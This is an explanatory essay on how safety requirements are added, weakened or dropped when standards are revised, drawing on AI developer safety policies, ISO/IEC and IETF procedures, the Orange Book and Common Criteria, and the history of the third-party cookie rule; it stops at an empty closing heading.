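# How Safety Requirements Are Added, Weakened and Dropped When AI Standards Are Revised

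## How standards are written, revised and enforced

A standard is a published document of requirements or recommendations for many organisations to follow, whether or not a law compels them. Standards bodies, governments and companies rewrite their standards for security, privacy and AI safety every few years, and changing a few words can change what organisations have to do. For example, Google DeepMind's published policy on severe risks defines how far a model has to speed up AI research before extra precautions apply. One version set the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and a later version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu (2026) traced this and hundreds of other changes in AI developers' safety policies in *Silent Revision*, and reports that DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as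 "sharpened". The later version removed the 2x figure and the baseline years, which were an outsider's best means of checking whether DeepMind had crossed its threshold.

Some security standards have decades of versions to compare, while AI rules have only a few years' worth. Comparing the older versions may help explain why the people who revise a standard add, loosen or drop safety requirements, and may help in judging how long today's AI safety requirements will last. Understanding these changes takes some knowledge of who writes standards, when they can change them, and why people follow them.

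### Who writes them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, where the group does its official work. More than 7,000 people take part in a year, all as individuals, even when an employer pays them to be there. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Under IETF guidance, this means a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. A committee of senior participants, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, then approves or refuses the result.

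The IETF charges only for meetings. The IETF (2026) listed early prices of $1,180 on site and $335 online for its week-long meeting in Vienna in July 2026. Its *Registration fee waivers* policy lets anyone who cannot afford the online fee skip it without giving a reason. Taking part can therefore be free, and the main obstacle is working time, which employers usually pay for. A volunteer with a day job elsewhere will struggle to match a company that assigns three engineers to a draft.

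The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. Under the joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), each national body chooses for each committee whether to be an active member, which must vote, or an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. National bodies also appoint the experts who draft the texts, but these experts act in a personal capacity. Approved non-profit groups, including trade associations, can comment and in some cases send experts, but they cannot vote. A company that wants to change an ISO text therefore has to work through its national body or an association. Meeting hosts may not charge a participation fee. National bodies' dues largely fund the central offices, and experts' employers mostly pay for the experts' travel and time.

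Europe also has formal standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with a similar structure. National bodies send experts and cast votes weighted by country size. But in Europe, the national members must adopt a finished European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so a requirement lost at European level can disappear from every member country at once.

Government agencies run a simpler process. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, write drafts at public expense. NIST then publishes the drafts, and anyone can comment for free, but the government makes the decisions and commenters have no vote.

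A company that writes its own policy makes all the decisions and pays all the costs, and outsiders take part only if it invites them. Such a policy covers only one organisation, so "standard" is a loose term for it. Zhu still uses the term, arguing that these policies turn the contested idea of catastrophic risk into levels and procedures that people can compare. The usage is reasonable, since regulators have begun to rely on these policies much as they rely on standards.

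### One revision, step by step

ISO and IEC have the most fully written-out procedure, which makes it the easiest place to see where a requirement can change.

Every ISO or IEC standard has a "stability date", which is at most five years away for a first edition and at most twelve years away after each renewal. Before that date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and it can start a revision at any earlier time. To start a revision, it needs a simple majority of the active members voting, or two-thirds if the revision would widen the standard's scope. A simple majority is enough to start a revision that narrows the scope, although the finished text must still win a two-thirds vote later. If the committee amends the standard instead of revising it, only part of the text is open to comment.

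During drafting, a working group of experts writes a new text and revises it until the group reaches consensus. Any participant can propose removing or weakening a requirement at this stage, and few outsiders follow the work.

At the comment stage, the committee draft goes to the national bodies for at least eight weeks. The committee has to respond to every comment but does not have to agree with any. Its chair then judges whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee has to hear sustained opposition and try to resolve it, but such opposition does not amount to a veto. The chair can skip the comment stage after consulting the secretariat and the project's leaders.

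All national bodies vote on the next draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A "no" vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons, and a "yes" vote may not be conditional. A country that likes a draft except for one deleted safeguard must therefore oppose the whole document or accept the deletion. The committee has its last chance to make technical changes after this vote. If it makes any, the final draft normally goes to a six-week vote, during which the technical content cannot change. New comments wait for the next review, which may be years away.

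ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to a year. This deadline gives drafters who cannot agree on a requirement a reason to leave it out and save the rest of the standard.

A new edition of a standard appears within six weeks of approval. Users then need a transition date, after which the old edition no longer counts. Someone other than the standard's authors may set this date, and whoever does can postpone a requirement without changing its wording. When a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, came out in October 2022, an association of accreditation bodies gave certified organisations until 31 October 2025 to switch to it.

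The IETF follows the same broad sequence, but different bodies make the decisions. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft consolidation of the IETF's procedures, keeps the rule that a new version of an established standard goes through the full process as if it were new. Anyone may comment during a "last call" of at least two weeks before approval, and anyone who objects to a decision has two months to appeal. The old and new versions can both remain standards where too much existing equipment depends on the old one, so a stricter version does not necessarily replace a weaker one.

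A company follows any of these steps only if it chooses to or a law requires it. Otherwise, it can change any sentence in its own standard on any day.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Most of the bargaining in a revision is over verbs. Take one requirement at three strengths:

- A developer **shall** test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- A developer **should** test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.
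- A developer **may** test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.

If a standard says a developer "shall" run a test, a developer that skips it cannot claim to conform, whereas "should" lets the developer skip the test and still conform. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), which defines these terms for the IETF, says there may be valid reasons to ignore a "should", but the implementer must first understand and weigh the consequences. Usually nobody checks whether the implementer has done so, which means that changing "shall" to "should" weakens a requirement much more than it appears to. "May" makes the test optional and adds no duty, though it can matter where another clause would otherwise have forbidden the activity.

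Bradner treats "must" as equivalent to "shall". The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law, and do not allow it for the standard's own requirements. Company policies often use neither word and instead describe what the company does ("we test each model before release"). Zhu counts such sentences as full-strength commitments, which seems right, since a reader would take them that way.

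An organisation can face risk even when a provision uses a softer verb. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warn that judges and contract partners may still expect a firm to have known and observed provisions that were not strictly binding. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider dropping it if it is not.

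### What can happen to a requirement

A requirement can have one of seven outcomes from one version to the next. Six come from Zhu's scheme for coding AI developers' policies. The seventh, deferral, is needed for laws and certification schemes, where much depends on when a requirement takes effect.

| Outcome | Meaning | The testing requirement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | It binds as much as before | Same duty, perhaps in new words |
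| Strengthened | It binds more | "... before release and every six months afterwards" |
| Weakened | It binds less | "A developer should test ..." |
| Removed | It is gone from the new version | No sentence |
| Relocated | It moves to a companion document or a non-binding part of the text | The sentence reappears in a guidance note |
| Deferred | The wording stays and the start date moves back | Same sentence, in force two years later |
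| Added | It has no counterpart in the old version | "A developer shall publish the results" |

A requirement can be weakened without changing its verb. One revised to read "A developer shall test each model above a certain size" still contains "shall" but may exempt most models. Zhu treats a change as material if it alters the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. If an edit tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu records a weakening. This is a cautious convention, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one.

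Relocation is the hardest outcome to judge because its effect depends on which document the requirement moves to. ISO and IEC "technical reports", for example, are not allowed to contain requirements, so a requirement moved into one becomes information that no one has to follow. A requirement moved into a companion document that a regulator enforces could remain as strong as it was, provided readers can find it.

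### Why anyone obeys

The ISO/IEC drafting rules note that publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract that refers to it can. The IETF likewise does not police the use of its protocols. Network protocols have some built-in enforcement, because a product that does not use the common format cannot communicate with other products. Safety and privacy requirements seldom have that advantage, because a product that does not meet them usually works just as well, at least from the seller's point of view.

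Standards bind companies most strongly when the law backs them. A legislature can write the requirement into a statute, or it can require companies to follow or publish a document that the legislature doesn't control. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. After any material modification, a developer must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Developers still largely choose what the framework says, so the law mainly ensures that people can see it.

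Contracts and purchasing rules give suppliers a financial reason to meet a standard. A buyer can refuse products that fall short, and when the buyer is a national government, suppliers may make their whole range comply because running two product lines costs more. This pressure lasts as long as the buyer insists on the standard. If a contract cites one dated edition, a later revision doesn't change the parties' obligations until someone updates the citation.

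When neither a law nor a contract applies, only concern for its reputation makes a company keep a published promise. Customers, employees or journalists would hold a breach against the company, but only if they noticed it, and a breach of a vague promise is hard to detect.

### Looser text, safer practice

A standard's strictness is often an unreliable measure of safety. In its guidelines, NIST dropped the old rule that people change their passwords at fixed intervals because the rule pushed them towards weaker ones, so removing the requirement improved safety. ISO and IEC also tell drafters to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. In their example, a standard can require a table to have four wooden legs or to pass certain tests of stability and strength. The second version drops a concrete instruction and may well produce a better table, but ISO and IEC warn that performance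 requirements can accidentally omit something important or lead to long and costly testing.

The same drafting rules bar requirements that nobody can verify, such as "sufficiently strong". Deleting such a phrase does little harm. But when a company replaces a number with vague wording like this, as DeepMind did with its doubling, readers lose a way to check on the company, whatever its engineers still do in private.

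An organisation's practice can differ from its written standard or policy. A company can delete its promise to run a test but keep running it out of habit or prudence, or keep the promise but run the test carelessly. Sociologists of organisations, whom Zhu cites, call this decoupling: the formal structure an organisation displays diverges from the work it does. Practice can also change before the text does. The IETF will not promote a specification to full Internet Standard until at least two independent implementations work together in wide use, so by then the text largely records what engineers already do. Comparing versions shows what an organisation has promised, but checking whether it kept the promise requires other evidence, such as test results, audits or inspections. For company policies, the public often has very little of that evidence.

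## From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria: evaluating secure computers

In the 1980s the US Defense Department tried to produce that kind of evidence for computer security. Government evaluators would inspect and grade commercial operating systems so that buyers could rely on the grade instead of inspecting the software themselves. The evaluators would use the department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon known as the Orange Book after its cover. Lipner (2015) recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He reviewed the criteria before publication, managed a project that aimed at the top grade and later worked at Microsoft, so some of the decisions he describes are his own.

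The military's problem began in the 1960s, when computers started to serve many users at once. An office might want to keep Top Secret files on a machine that people with only Secret clearance also used, and no existing system reliably kept those people out of the files. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), an Air Force panel reported in 1972 that teams sent to break into existing systems had succeeded every time.

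The Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed instead for commercial vendors to build the systems and a government centre to grade them. Vendors disliked this less than building to government specifications. Walker proposed putting the centre in the civilian Commerce Department, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, vowed to go to the President to stop it. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981.

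### What each grade required

The department published the criteria in August 1983 and made them a departmental standard in December 1985, "with a few changes", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*. Each class included the requirements of the class below it.

| Class | What the system did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or nothing | None |
| C1 | Let users decide who could open their files | Security tests and basic documents |
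| C2 | Also logged each person's actions and cleared old data from reused storage | As for C1 |
| B1 | Also labelled data by classification and blocked flows to users without clearance | At least an informal model of the security rules |
| B2 | Extended the labels to every part of the system | A formal model of the rules, a full description of the trusted part, a search for covert channels |
| B3 | Sent every access through a trusted part small enough to analyse | A "convincing argument" that the description matched the model |
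| A1 | Same as B3 | A formal design specification, with proof where tools allowed that it matched the model |

The "trusted part" is the hardware and software that enforces the security rules. A covert channel is a way to leak data without transferring a file. For example, a program that can read secrets might fill and empty the disk in a pattern that a program without clearance can read by watching the free space.

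Higher classes also required stricter testing. Evaluators had to find a B2 system "relatively resistant to penetration". A B3 system had to be resistant without that qualifier, and testing had to reveal no design flaws and no more than a few correctable coding errors. An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system, so its buyer paid extra only for better evidence that it was secure.

Drafts had included a higher class, A2, which required proof that the code matched the design. The final text moved this requirement to a speculative section on what lay "beyond A1". Specialists in one early project could verify only two to six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. Two researchers in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, called verifying a design but not its code a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, of the research institute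 SRI, defended the choice, arguing that code proofs were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead.

Another requirement became stricter during drafting. The 1982 drafts allowed a B1 system to carry labels even if it didn't stop programs from copying secrets into less protected files, but the final text required it to prevent such copying. Lipner attributes the change to an assumption that labels would soon be everywhere, so application writers would need them to work the same way in every class. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" and expected vendors to move quickly to the higher classes.

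### Why few high-rated systems reached the market

Few vendors moved on to the higher classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations of all kinds, including repeat evaluations of the same product, and only 15 were at B2 or above.

Even the lower grades were harder to get than vendors expected. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the machine too much, although a competitor's product did so and received C2. Evaluators and vendors also argued over what the text meant, in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. By the mid-1980s evaluators were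 demanding extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the standard had not been revised and its published criteria required very little design documentation for those grades. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own engineers didn't use.

Evaluation for A1, the top grade, took years. The System Development Corporation began Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, in 1984, and Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. An evaluation that long suits a product that hardly changes, unlike operating systems or the AI models that outside assessors now examine.

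The best figures on the labour that formal methods require come from LOCK, a government-funded system that aimed at A1 or better. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) reports that the formal specifications and proofs took 37,581 hours, on top of 64,448 hours of ordinary work on the trusted software, an increase of about 58%. The formal work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But when the same company turned LOCK into a mail filter for military networks, only 14% of all the flaws it detected were of a kind that formal methods could catch, because the proofs covered only the properties in the model.

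Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran into nearly all of these difficulties with the VAX security kernel. A security kernel is a small core that checks every access to data. DEC conceived the project for its popular VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. DEC never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, though the engineers were confident of an A1 rating.

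Full field testing with outside customers began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model DEC had designed the kernel for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential users complained. The product was also designed for many users sharing one machine, while customers were moving to individual workstations. US export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked sales even to close allies, shrinking the market for products the government had asked industry to build.

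DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was a better business decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers, but Honeywell's experience supports him. Its original SCOMP had an A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 units. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work.

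Government buyers could have changed this calculation. Instead, as one participant recalled to MacKenzie and Pottinger, agencies put strong security requirements into their requests for bids and then waived or weakened them. Secure systems cost more and lagged behind ordinary products, so buyers chose the ordinary products, and the low sales raised the price of secure systems further.

Faster evaluation might not have been enough, though. Commercial customers had no use for military classification labels, and in a Navy experiment with secure email, a system built on the standard model proved almost unusable. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, adds in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes were written for standalone computers, which soon became unusual as networks spread.

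In 1987 a government committee adopted a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations increased, and agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that lacked a C2 evaluation. Lipner reports no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the emphasis moved to C2. The B3 and A1 requirements stayed in print unchanged, but vendors stopped trying to meet them.

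### Separating what a product does from how closely anyone checks it

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so allied governments set up their own schemes. Around 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). ITSEC rated assurance on a scale from E0 to E6, separately from security functions.

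Under the Orange Book, a developer could not earn A1's level of proof without also building the military labelling functions. European critics, especially in Britain, thought this ruled out simple, useful devices with few functions and very strong evidence that those functions worked. They also suspected that proof had gone badly in the United States partly because developers had to apply it to large, complicated systems.

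American defenders of the Orange Book had designed the bundles for buyers who were not security experts. A programme manager might not know what went into a B2 system but could learn where to use one. One of the people behind the Orange Book warned MacKenzie and Pottinger that if people could pick and choose, "they will get hurt real bad".

Vendors that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. Governments began discussing a joint scheme in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade the Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. It largely followed the European approach. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". They measure only how thoroughly someone has checked the product.

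The vendor lists the functions it wants checked in a separate document, the "security target", along with the threats it assumes and the assurance level it seeks. It can base the security target on a "protection profile", a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product, usually written by a government or a group of users. A laboratory then checks the product against the security target, and a certification body issues the certificate. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, points out that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers probably expected. The vendor therefore had a great deal of influence over the requirements its own product was checked against.

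### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate and publicised the result heavily, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification accurately described it as independent auditing against a recognised standard.

Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. "Controlled access protection" was the Orange Book's name for C2. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and disclaimed any protection against determined, well-funded attackers. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival operating system, concluded in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that nobody should connect such a system to the internet or use it for email. He conceded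 that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems and that commercial Unix-type systems were no better.

He rightly compared a certificate without its requirements to a guarantee that a program will paint the screen red, given to a customer who needs it black. He went too far when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, because EAL4 required evaluators to look at a sample of the code. Jarvis complained, with some justification, that people on both sides of such arguments overstated what an assurance level meant.

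The certificate also covered only certain versions of the system. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific patch. A customer who installed the next security update was running a version that the laboratory had not checked.

The Orange Book's bundles had also allowed ratings that held only under restrictive conditions. In 1996 the C2 rating of Windows NT, an earlier Microsoft system, applied only to machines that were off the network and had their floppy drives disabled. The Common Criteria mainly changed the label. C2 was visibly near the bottom of the old scale, whereas level 4 of 7 sounds respectable even when the functions behind it are roughly those of C2. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) blamed "grade inflation" in a community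 worried that people would find assurance impossibly difficult. He added that the NSA had seen no need to publish guidance for higher-level evaluations because nobody was asking for them.

### Shorter evaluations and fixed tests

By the late 1990s independent researchers were regularly finding security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Some national schemes began to question the process as early as 2005. The member countries eventually decided that detailed examinations, with their extensive design documents, brought no benefit. They turned to protection profiles that specify a product's security features narrowly and set out the tests for each feature.

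The US scheme, which succeeded the NSA centre, went furthest. In March 2014 it said that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would only run tightly specified tests of particular features. The same year, the countries that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates lowered the general limit on recognition from EAL4 to EAL2, but kept it at EAL4 for products tested against profiles they had developed together.

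The agencies had good reasons to prefer a fixed list of tests. It is quicker and cheaper than reviewing thousands of pages of design documents, and buyers can compare results because every product in a category faces the same tests. It also avoids the problem with the Windows 2000 evaluation, where the vendor chose the requirements.

Critics say the agencies gave up on examining a system as a whole. A test can confirm that a login screen locks after five wrong passwords without revealing a flaw in the code next to it. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Paul Karger and Roger Schell argued that Multics, a design from the 1960s, was still more secure than the systems of the day, which suggests that the older tradition had something worth keeping. Both men had a stake in that tradition, since Schell had been deputy director of the NSA centre and the two had evaluated Multics in the 1970s.

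The critics are probably right about B3 and A1, where the requirements shaped how engineers built a system, but those classes had lost their market by about 1990. In the reviews they abandoned in 2014, the agencies mostly examined documents for ordinary commercial products, and there is little sign that this had made the products safer. But the new approach did not restore the deeper examination that buyers had declined to pay for.

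### Europe's scheme in 2025 and 2026

European governments have kept more of the depth of evaluation. A group of them recognised one another's certificates under an older agreement, SOG-IS. The European Commission built on SOG-IS procedures when it adopted the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, in January 2024. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the separate national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. atsec runs testing laboratories and a certification body, so it has a commercial interest in the new scheme.

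EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and both depend on how hard the laboratory tries to break the product. "Substantial" covers the two lowest of the five Common Criteria grades of vulnerability analysis, and "high" covers the other three (Viou, 2026). The effort put into attacking a product is a better basis for a label than the volume of its documentation. A laboratory needs accreditation for either level. For "high", it also needs authorisation from a national authority and must be able to judge whether a product resists attackers with significant skills and resources. Certified products remain subject to monitoring and vulnerability handling while the certificate lasts, which partly addresses the old problem of certificates going out of date.

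An applicant may still write its own security target without a protection profile, so a buyer has to read the target as carefully as in 2002. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes the scheme as voluntary. Common Criteria members outside the EU accept its certificates on conditions that include extra oversight by a national authority when a private body issues the certificate. ENISA calls this arrangement a short-term solution. Evaluators may use the previous version of the Common Criteria until the end of 2027.

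For some products, though, the profile is compulsory. EUCC lists profiles that products in certain categories must meet, and separate EU laws require particular profiles for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, and for devices that create electronic signatures. These are small devices with a few well-defined functions, much closer to what the British critics of the Orange Book had in mind than to a general-purpose operating system. Their makers also cannot rely on a buyer to waive the requirement, because it is in the law.

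## Third-party cookies in the web's cookie standard

In 1997, the first formal standard for web cookies required browsers to refuse cookies from sites the user had not chosen to visit, unless the user switched them on. No law or large buyer forced browser makers to comply, and the makers of the main browsers ignored the requirement. It stayed in the standard for fourteen years.

### How an advertisement sets a cookie

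A web server ordinarily doesn't link a request to earlier ones from the same browser, so an online shop would lose track of a customer's basket each time they opened a new page. Netscape, whose new Navigator browser would dominate the market by the end of 1995, solved this problem in 1994 with the cookie, a short piece of text that a server sends along with a page. The browser stores the text and returns it with later requests to the same server, so the server can recognise the browser and find the customer's basket.

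Suppose a news page includes an advertisement whose picture is stored on an advertising company's server. The browser fetches the picture without asking the reader, and the company can send a cookie with it. This is a third-party cookie because it comes from the advertising company, which the reader may never have heard of, and not from the news site the reader chose to visit.

The browser usually also sends the company the address of the page the picture is for. If the company supplies advertisements to both a shoe shop and a medical site, the browser returns the same cookie from each, and the company can build a list of pages opened in that browser. The list has no name on it at first, but the company can add one if the reader gives their details to a site that passes them on.

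### The subgroup writes a privacy rule

In December 1995 the IETF's working group on HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, set up a subgroup to standardise cookies, led by David Kristol of Bell Labs. Its eight members included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's original specification. Kristol hoped the subgroup would adopt his own, simpler design, but it chose Netscape's because browsers and sites already used it.

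Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, contributed most to the privacy rule. He worked out that an outside company could use third-party cookies to build profiles of users, and he persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. An EU directive of October 1995 had just called for people's informed consent before collecting their personal data. The subgroup barely knew that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which became one of the best known, was incorporated in January 1996 and first came up in the discussions that June.

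The IETF's steering group, which had to approve the text, wanted it stricter. Under the draft, reading a page's source code was an acceptable way for users to check where a request would go, though few people would do this. Kristol had settled for that method to avoid dictating browser design. After the steering group objected in October 1996, he and one of its members agreed to concede in the text that "some users might not consider it acceptable for this purpose".

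The IETF publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and the first three versions of the cookie standard are all titled *HTTP State Management Mechanism*. The first, RFC 2109 (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), barred browsers from exchanging cookies with another site's server when they fetched something the user had no chance to review. Browsers could offer options to override this rule, but only "so long as these override options default to 'off'".

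The subgroup essentially finished this text in seven months, and approval and publication took another seven. During those fourteen months, Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, grew from a marginal product into a serious competitor to Navigator, and advertising networks became common. The rule would have cost hardly anyone money when the subgroup started work, but by February 1997 it threatened companies whose business depended on tracking.

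### The advertising networks protest

The advertising networks felt the IETF had ambushed them. Anyone could have joined the mailing list for free, but the networks had not known the IETF was writing a cookie standard. Kristol later wondered whether the subgroup should have told them.

In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick asked the working group to change the rule. He argued that turning third-party cookies off by default was basically the same as banning them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Hedlund (1997), the subgroup's notetaker, replied that the subgroup had explicitly intended to disallow third-party cookies unless a user deliberately enabled them.

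Merriman was probably right about defaults. The web analytics company WebSideStory later found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. The low rate is weak evidence of what people wanted, since many didn't know that cookies existed or had no convenient way to choose among them.

Yaron Goland of Microsoft argued that the rule could hurt small sites that depended on advertising and so make the web less varied. He also thought the IETF should not set requirements for a browser's user interface. The rule's defenders answered that the networks could still deliver advertisements and would only be unable to follow people between sites. That was true, but networks could charge more for targeted advertisements, so the loss might have been considerable.

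A more awkward objection was that companies could share information about users without third-party cookies. One participant had warned in 1996 that if the standard blocked the visible methods, sites would turn to hidden ones and users would have a false sense of security. Holtman replied that the rule was meant only to remove some behaviour that was contrary to users' expectations, not to make the web private.

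After 69 messages in seven days, the working group's chair, Larry Masinter, halted the discussion and invited the critics to draft an alternative. Dan Jaye of Engage Technologies proposed what became known as "certified cookies". A company would obtain a certificate stating how it would use the information it collected, and private auditors would check that it complied. Users could then set their browsers to accept cookies for some purposes and refuse them for others. The group preferred to treat this as an addition to the standard, because browsers would still need a rule for cookies without certificates.

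The networks also insisted that their profiles were anonymous and that they had no plans to connect them to names. When reporters asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. In January 2000, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing database company, led to a federal investigation after reports that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

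### The rule comes out and goes back in

A technical fault gave the critics a second chance to challenge the privacy rule. RFC 2109 added new fields to Netscape's cookie format, and Internet Explorer treated one of them as the cookie itself and sent the wrong information back to the server. Microsoft had 20–30% of the browser market, so the working group had to start revising the standard almost as soon as it appeared, and the revision opened every part of it to change.

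By August 1997 participants were repeating the same arguments. Masinter wrote that the privacy dispute was holding up the rest of the protocol and suggested splitting the document. In October Kristol issued a draft without the disputed rule, noting that he had removed it temporarily. The group would agree on the format first and return to privacy afterwards.

This was risky, because restoring a deleted requirement takes fresh agreement. But when Kristol restored the rule in February 1998, nobody objected, even though he tried to provoke comments. People may have been tired of the subject. Opponents also had little reason to keep fighting a rule they expected browser makers to ignore. They had heard on the mailing list the previous summer that neither Microsoft nor Netscape would implement the new standard, and one participant, who worked for a major vendor, had told Kristol that the company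 would never support it.

The steering group then held the document up for more than two years because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy. It released the new version, RFC 2965, in October 2000, with a companion document identifying uses of cookies that the IETF did not recommend or believed to be harmful. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 2000), as the new version was titled, said that a browser "MUST disable all cookie processing" when it automatically fetches something from a third party. Any option to override this still had to be off by default. The document also allowed for a future mechanism, such as Jaye's, to lift the restriction "under controlled conditions".

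The revision also corrected a drafting mistake. Read literally, the 1997 text barred a site's own images from setting cookies unless the page had already used one. The correction narrowed the rule's wording but left the restriction on advertising networks intact.

### Why the browser makers could ignore it

Kristol thought the browser makers' choice was unsurprising. Microsoft and Netscape gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted advertising, and most advertising networks wanted to target it. Neither company had much to gain by annoying its paying customers to satisfy users who disliked tracking but had paid nothing for the browser.

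Refusing third-party cookies could also break features that depended on them, so no browser maker had a commercial reason to be the first to follow the rule.

A separate problem was that, to fix the fault with Internet Explorer, RFC 2965 introduced a second set of cookie headers, the lines of control information that accompany a page. Sites would have had to send both sets for years, which would have added overhead for little benefit. When Kristol asked about implementations in 1998, he heard of a few in browsers and none in servers. *Standardized cookies never took off*, a later blog post, reports that everyone still used Netscape's original method.

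But this doesn't explain what happened to the privacy rule, because a browser maker could have turned off third-party cookies without adopting anything else in the document. Netscape added a setting that let users refuse them but left them on by default, so it did not follow the standard's most important privacy provision. The standard was still useful to Netscape in Washington, where the company's public policy counsel was telling the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that standards bodies had given users more control over cookies and that upcoming Netscape products would include the improvements.

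The IETF could not compel either company. It later refused banks' request to keep an older form of encryption in TLS 1.3, and that decision had far more effect because browser makers supported it.

Kristol took some comfort in the publicity, believing that RFC 2109 had helped start a public argument about cookies and had made online privacy a matter for governments. That seems fair, although the DoubleClick affair probably did more to convince people that the danger was real.

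### The 2011 version describes what browsers do

Barth (2011) wrote the next version, RFC 6265 (*HTTP State Management Mechanism*), to describe cookies "as they are actually used on the Internet", which he said none of the earlier documents had done. It replaced RFC 2965, and Barth asked the IETF to reclassify both earlier RFCs as "Historic".

Barth called third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" and explained how they allow tracking. But he gave browsers "wide latitude to experiment" with their own policies and endorsed none of them. He repeated the old objection that blocking often fails, since two cooperating sites can track a user by putting identifying information into web addresses. The 2011 version also weakened the text on other controls. It said only that browsers "SHOULD" provide a way to disable cookies completely, whereas the 2000 version said that they "SHALL at least allow"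 users to do so.

Comparing the texts alone would show that the third-party rule was kept in 2000 and removed in 2011, but not that the main browsers had never followed it. The requirement failed in practice when Netscape and Microsoft declined to implement it, and Barth's revision later removed it from the text to match.

There was a good case for doing this. Engineers who have learned to disregard one "must" may disregard others, and Barth's document gave them an accurate description to build from. But privacy advocates could no longer argue that a browser violated a current internet standard. That argument had achieved very little in fourteen years, so Barth probably gave up less than the change in wording suggests.

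### Browsers tighten their defaults

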